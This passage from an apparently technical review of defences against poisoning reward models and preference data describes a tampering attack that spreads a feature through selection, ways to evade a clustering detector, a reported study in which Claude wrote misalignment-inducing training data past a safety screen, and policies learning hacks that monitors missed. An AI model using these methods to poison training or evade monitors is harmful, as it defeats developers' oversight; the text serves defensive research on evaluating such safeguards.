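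Splitting the data can't expose a bias like this, because the reward model trained on each split learns it. If a developer divided these pairs among 20 reward models, each would get 256. In about 105 of those, only the winning response would mention AI, and there would probably be none in which only the losing response did. Splitting by annotator would give the same result. Splitting by the model that wrote the responses might help, but only if the developer collected responses from several unrelated models.

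The researchers did not test disjoint splits, but they tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models that start from the same base model. With WARM, mentions of AI still rose to 100%, and they rose faster than with the two other robust methods, which limited them to 59% and 67%. Those two methods improved quality less, however. Their policies beat the starting policy 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the WARM policy. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model slowed the growth of the bias by the fifth round, but it also slowed the improvement in quality.

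A second, clean reward model doesn't solve the problem either. The four outside reward models that favoured answers without "AI" in matched pairs still increased mentions of it when they chose among the policy's answers, because the answers with the word were better. The outside models would therefore disagree with the tampered one on matched pairs but largely agree with it on the policy's outputs. A developer would have to suspect a particular feature already, and rewrite answers with and without it, to see the disagreement.

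This attack requires more access than flipping labels, because someone has to shape the policy before preference training begins. Answers with the unwanted feature must also be better than answers without it. When the two were equally good, selection did not spread the feature, but a slight advantage in quality was enough to raise mentions from 11% to 33% when the reward model chose among 16 candidates. It is not yet known whether ordinary training creates such links between a feature and quality.

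*Alignment Tampering* also proposes a detector. It samples 512 responses to a prompt and checks whether the high-reward and low-reward ones form separate clusters. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary one, and "can you" was the most common word pair in the flagged prompts. This could help a developer find the trigger. But the detector's AUROC for deciding whether a particular prompt contained the trigger was only 0.74, with a false positive rate of 56%. The detector relies on a sharp contrast between good and bad answers. An attacker who knew this could settle for a smaller difference in quality, though the bias would then grow more slowly.

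### Practising against a screen

An attacker who can see what a filter rejects can keep trying. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a safety screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play.

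An attacker who makes enough independent attempts will eventually get past even a good screen. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is 87%. A developer can make it harder to practise by not telling contributors which items failed, or by counting failures against the account that submitted them. These measures won't help much if the screen is a public model or a published method, because the attacker can then practise in private.

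Some poison gets past defences that the attacker hasn't practised against. Draganov and colleagues tested poisoned data against defences with unrealistic advantages. One was a language model that knew the target entity and removed anything that might relate to it, and another paraphrased the data. The poison survived both and worked on models from several families. The researchers can't identify which part of the data carries it, so a developer wouldn't know what to search for. The poisoned data consisted of supervised examples, and the result may not hold for preference pairs.

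### Attackers who react during training

Most certificates assume that the attacker chooses all the poison before training starts. Developers who buy feedback in weekly batches or collect it from live users give attackers a chance to watch the model and adjust. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives a certificate for this situation. It assumes that the attacker sees the model's parameters at every step and that each new item is poisoned with a fixed probability ε.

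The proof works like bookkeeping. Write θ for the model's current parameters, θ′ for its parameters after the next update, and ℓ(θ) for the harm it does in its current state. Choose any function λ that assigns a number to each state. The certificate is the largest value that the attacker can give the following expression, over all states and all permitted items:

ℓ(θ) + average of λ(θ′) − λ(θ)

If this value never exceeds some limit, the average harm over a long run can't exceed the limit either, because the changes in λ cancel out from one step to the next. Any λ gives a valid certificate, but the limit is tighter when λ is high in states from which the attacker could do a lot of damage later.

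The certified limit on harm is difficult to compute, but Bose and colleagues have computed it for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. In their image tests, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the harm from three kinds of attack always stayed below the limit. They also trained a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, by applying a linear score to fixed features from BERT, an older language model. According to the certificates, poor choices of learning rate and regularization left this model much more exposed to poisoning. The method has not yet been extended to deep networks, including ordinary reward models.

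The probability ε limits how much data the attacker can corrupt at each step, not in total. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 comparisons a week and an attacker can corrupt 1,000 in a year. That is 0.2% of the year's data, but 10% of a single week's if the attacker corrupts them all in that week. A certificate for ε = 1% would not cover that week. In a simple average, later honest data would gradually dilute the damage. Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that adding clean data does little to prevent a backdoor when the poison is mixed evenly through it, although clean training afterwards can weaken one. In one test, 100 examples chosen to oppose the planted behaviour cut its success rate to below 30%, but choosing such examples requires knowing the behaviour.

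There are also limits on what any rule for combining feedback can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make a policy almost arbitrarily bad while trying only to get a policy they like better, not to do damage. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

Their median method does better, but its guarantee needs a lot of data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the gap between its policy and the best one is at most:

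√(d/k) + κk√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of labellers and n the number of comparisons from each. The factor κ grows when the comparisons cover the best policy's behaviour poorly. The first term becomes small only when labellers greatly outnumber features, and a reward model can have thousands of features. The second term stays constant only if the number of comparisons per labeller grows with the square of the number of labellers. The paper's definition of strategyproofness holds everyone else's feedback fixed, so it doesn't guarantee protection against one person who controls several accounts.

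### Which defences have faced an adaptive attacker

Researchers have tested few published defences against an opponent that adapted to them, and in several tests the opponent was the policy being trained rather than a person.

| Defence | What adapted to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voting by models trained on disjoint splits | Any attacker within the budget, by proof | Holds for a handful of changes to 160,000 pairs |
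| Certified linear classifiers (Bose and colleagues) | Attacks that used the current parameters at each step | Harm stayed below the certified limit |
| Safety screen for training data (Balcells Obeso and colleagues) | Claude, over repeated attempts | Harmful data passed |
| Probes and judges during reinforcement learning (Wong and colleagues) | The policy, when training penalized flagged answers | The policy often learned hacks that the monitors missed |
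| Statistical detectors for preference pairs (Wu, Pathmanathan, Duan and their colleagues) | Nothing, since the attacks were not designed around them | Most of the poison usually got through |
| Disagreement between reward models trained on disjoint splits | Nothing | None of these studies tested it |

The detectors for preference pairs did so badly that an adaptive test would add little. BadReward's poison, for example, evaded them even though it wasn't designed to. Disagreement between splits most needs an adaptive test, because its weaknesses are easy to predict and nobody knows how hard they are to exploit.

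### What a fair test would measure

A detection rate against one fixed attack is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who can choose another. A more informative measure is the factor by which the defence increases the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs. Let C₀ be the smallest number that produces a chosen effect in the finished policy, such as naming a brand in 20% of answers, when there is no defence. Let C₁ be the smallest number that produces the same effect when the attacker knows the defence and the developer acts on its flags. The factor is then C₁/C₀. For 20 random splits of the data, it should be about 20 if the effect depends on the number of poisoned pairs in a split, and about 1 if it depends on their share of the split.

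Researchers should do the same calculation for the number of accounts an attacker needs, since a defence can raise one requirement while lowering the other. They should also repeat it for datasets of different sizes. Otherwise, the share and number of poisoned examples will rise together, as they did in PoisonBench.

Test results depend on what the attacker knows, so evaluators should report them for several levels of knowledge. One attacker might know only the general method, another might also know which split each contributor belongs to, and a third might be able to query the detector a hundred times. The developers of the defence should fix its thresholds before the attack begins, and a separate team should design the attacks, with enough time and computing power to try several approaches. The published estimate of the resources an attack needs should come from the successful attack that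 used the fewest, not from an average over all attempts.

The clean data should include honest annotators with minority preferences, such as those from a country where the brand is popular. A detector that flags them as often as it flags the attacker cannot distinguish poisoning from unusual opinions. Researchers should set the false positive rate on this data and report how much accuracy the reward model loses when the developer removes everything flagged. They should also test the finished policy with and without the trigger, because a detector can find many poisoned pairs and still leave enough for the backdoor to work.

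Finally, the test needs to include enough independent attacks. If a detector catches all of 20 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 attacks without a miss. At 20 reward models per attack, this would require training 6,000 models, so the first tests will probably have to use small models.
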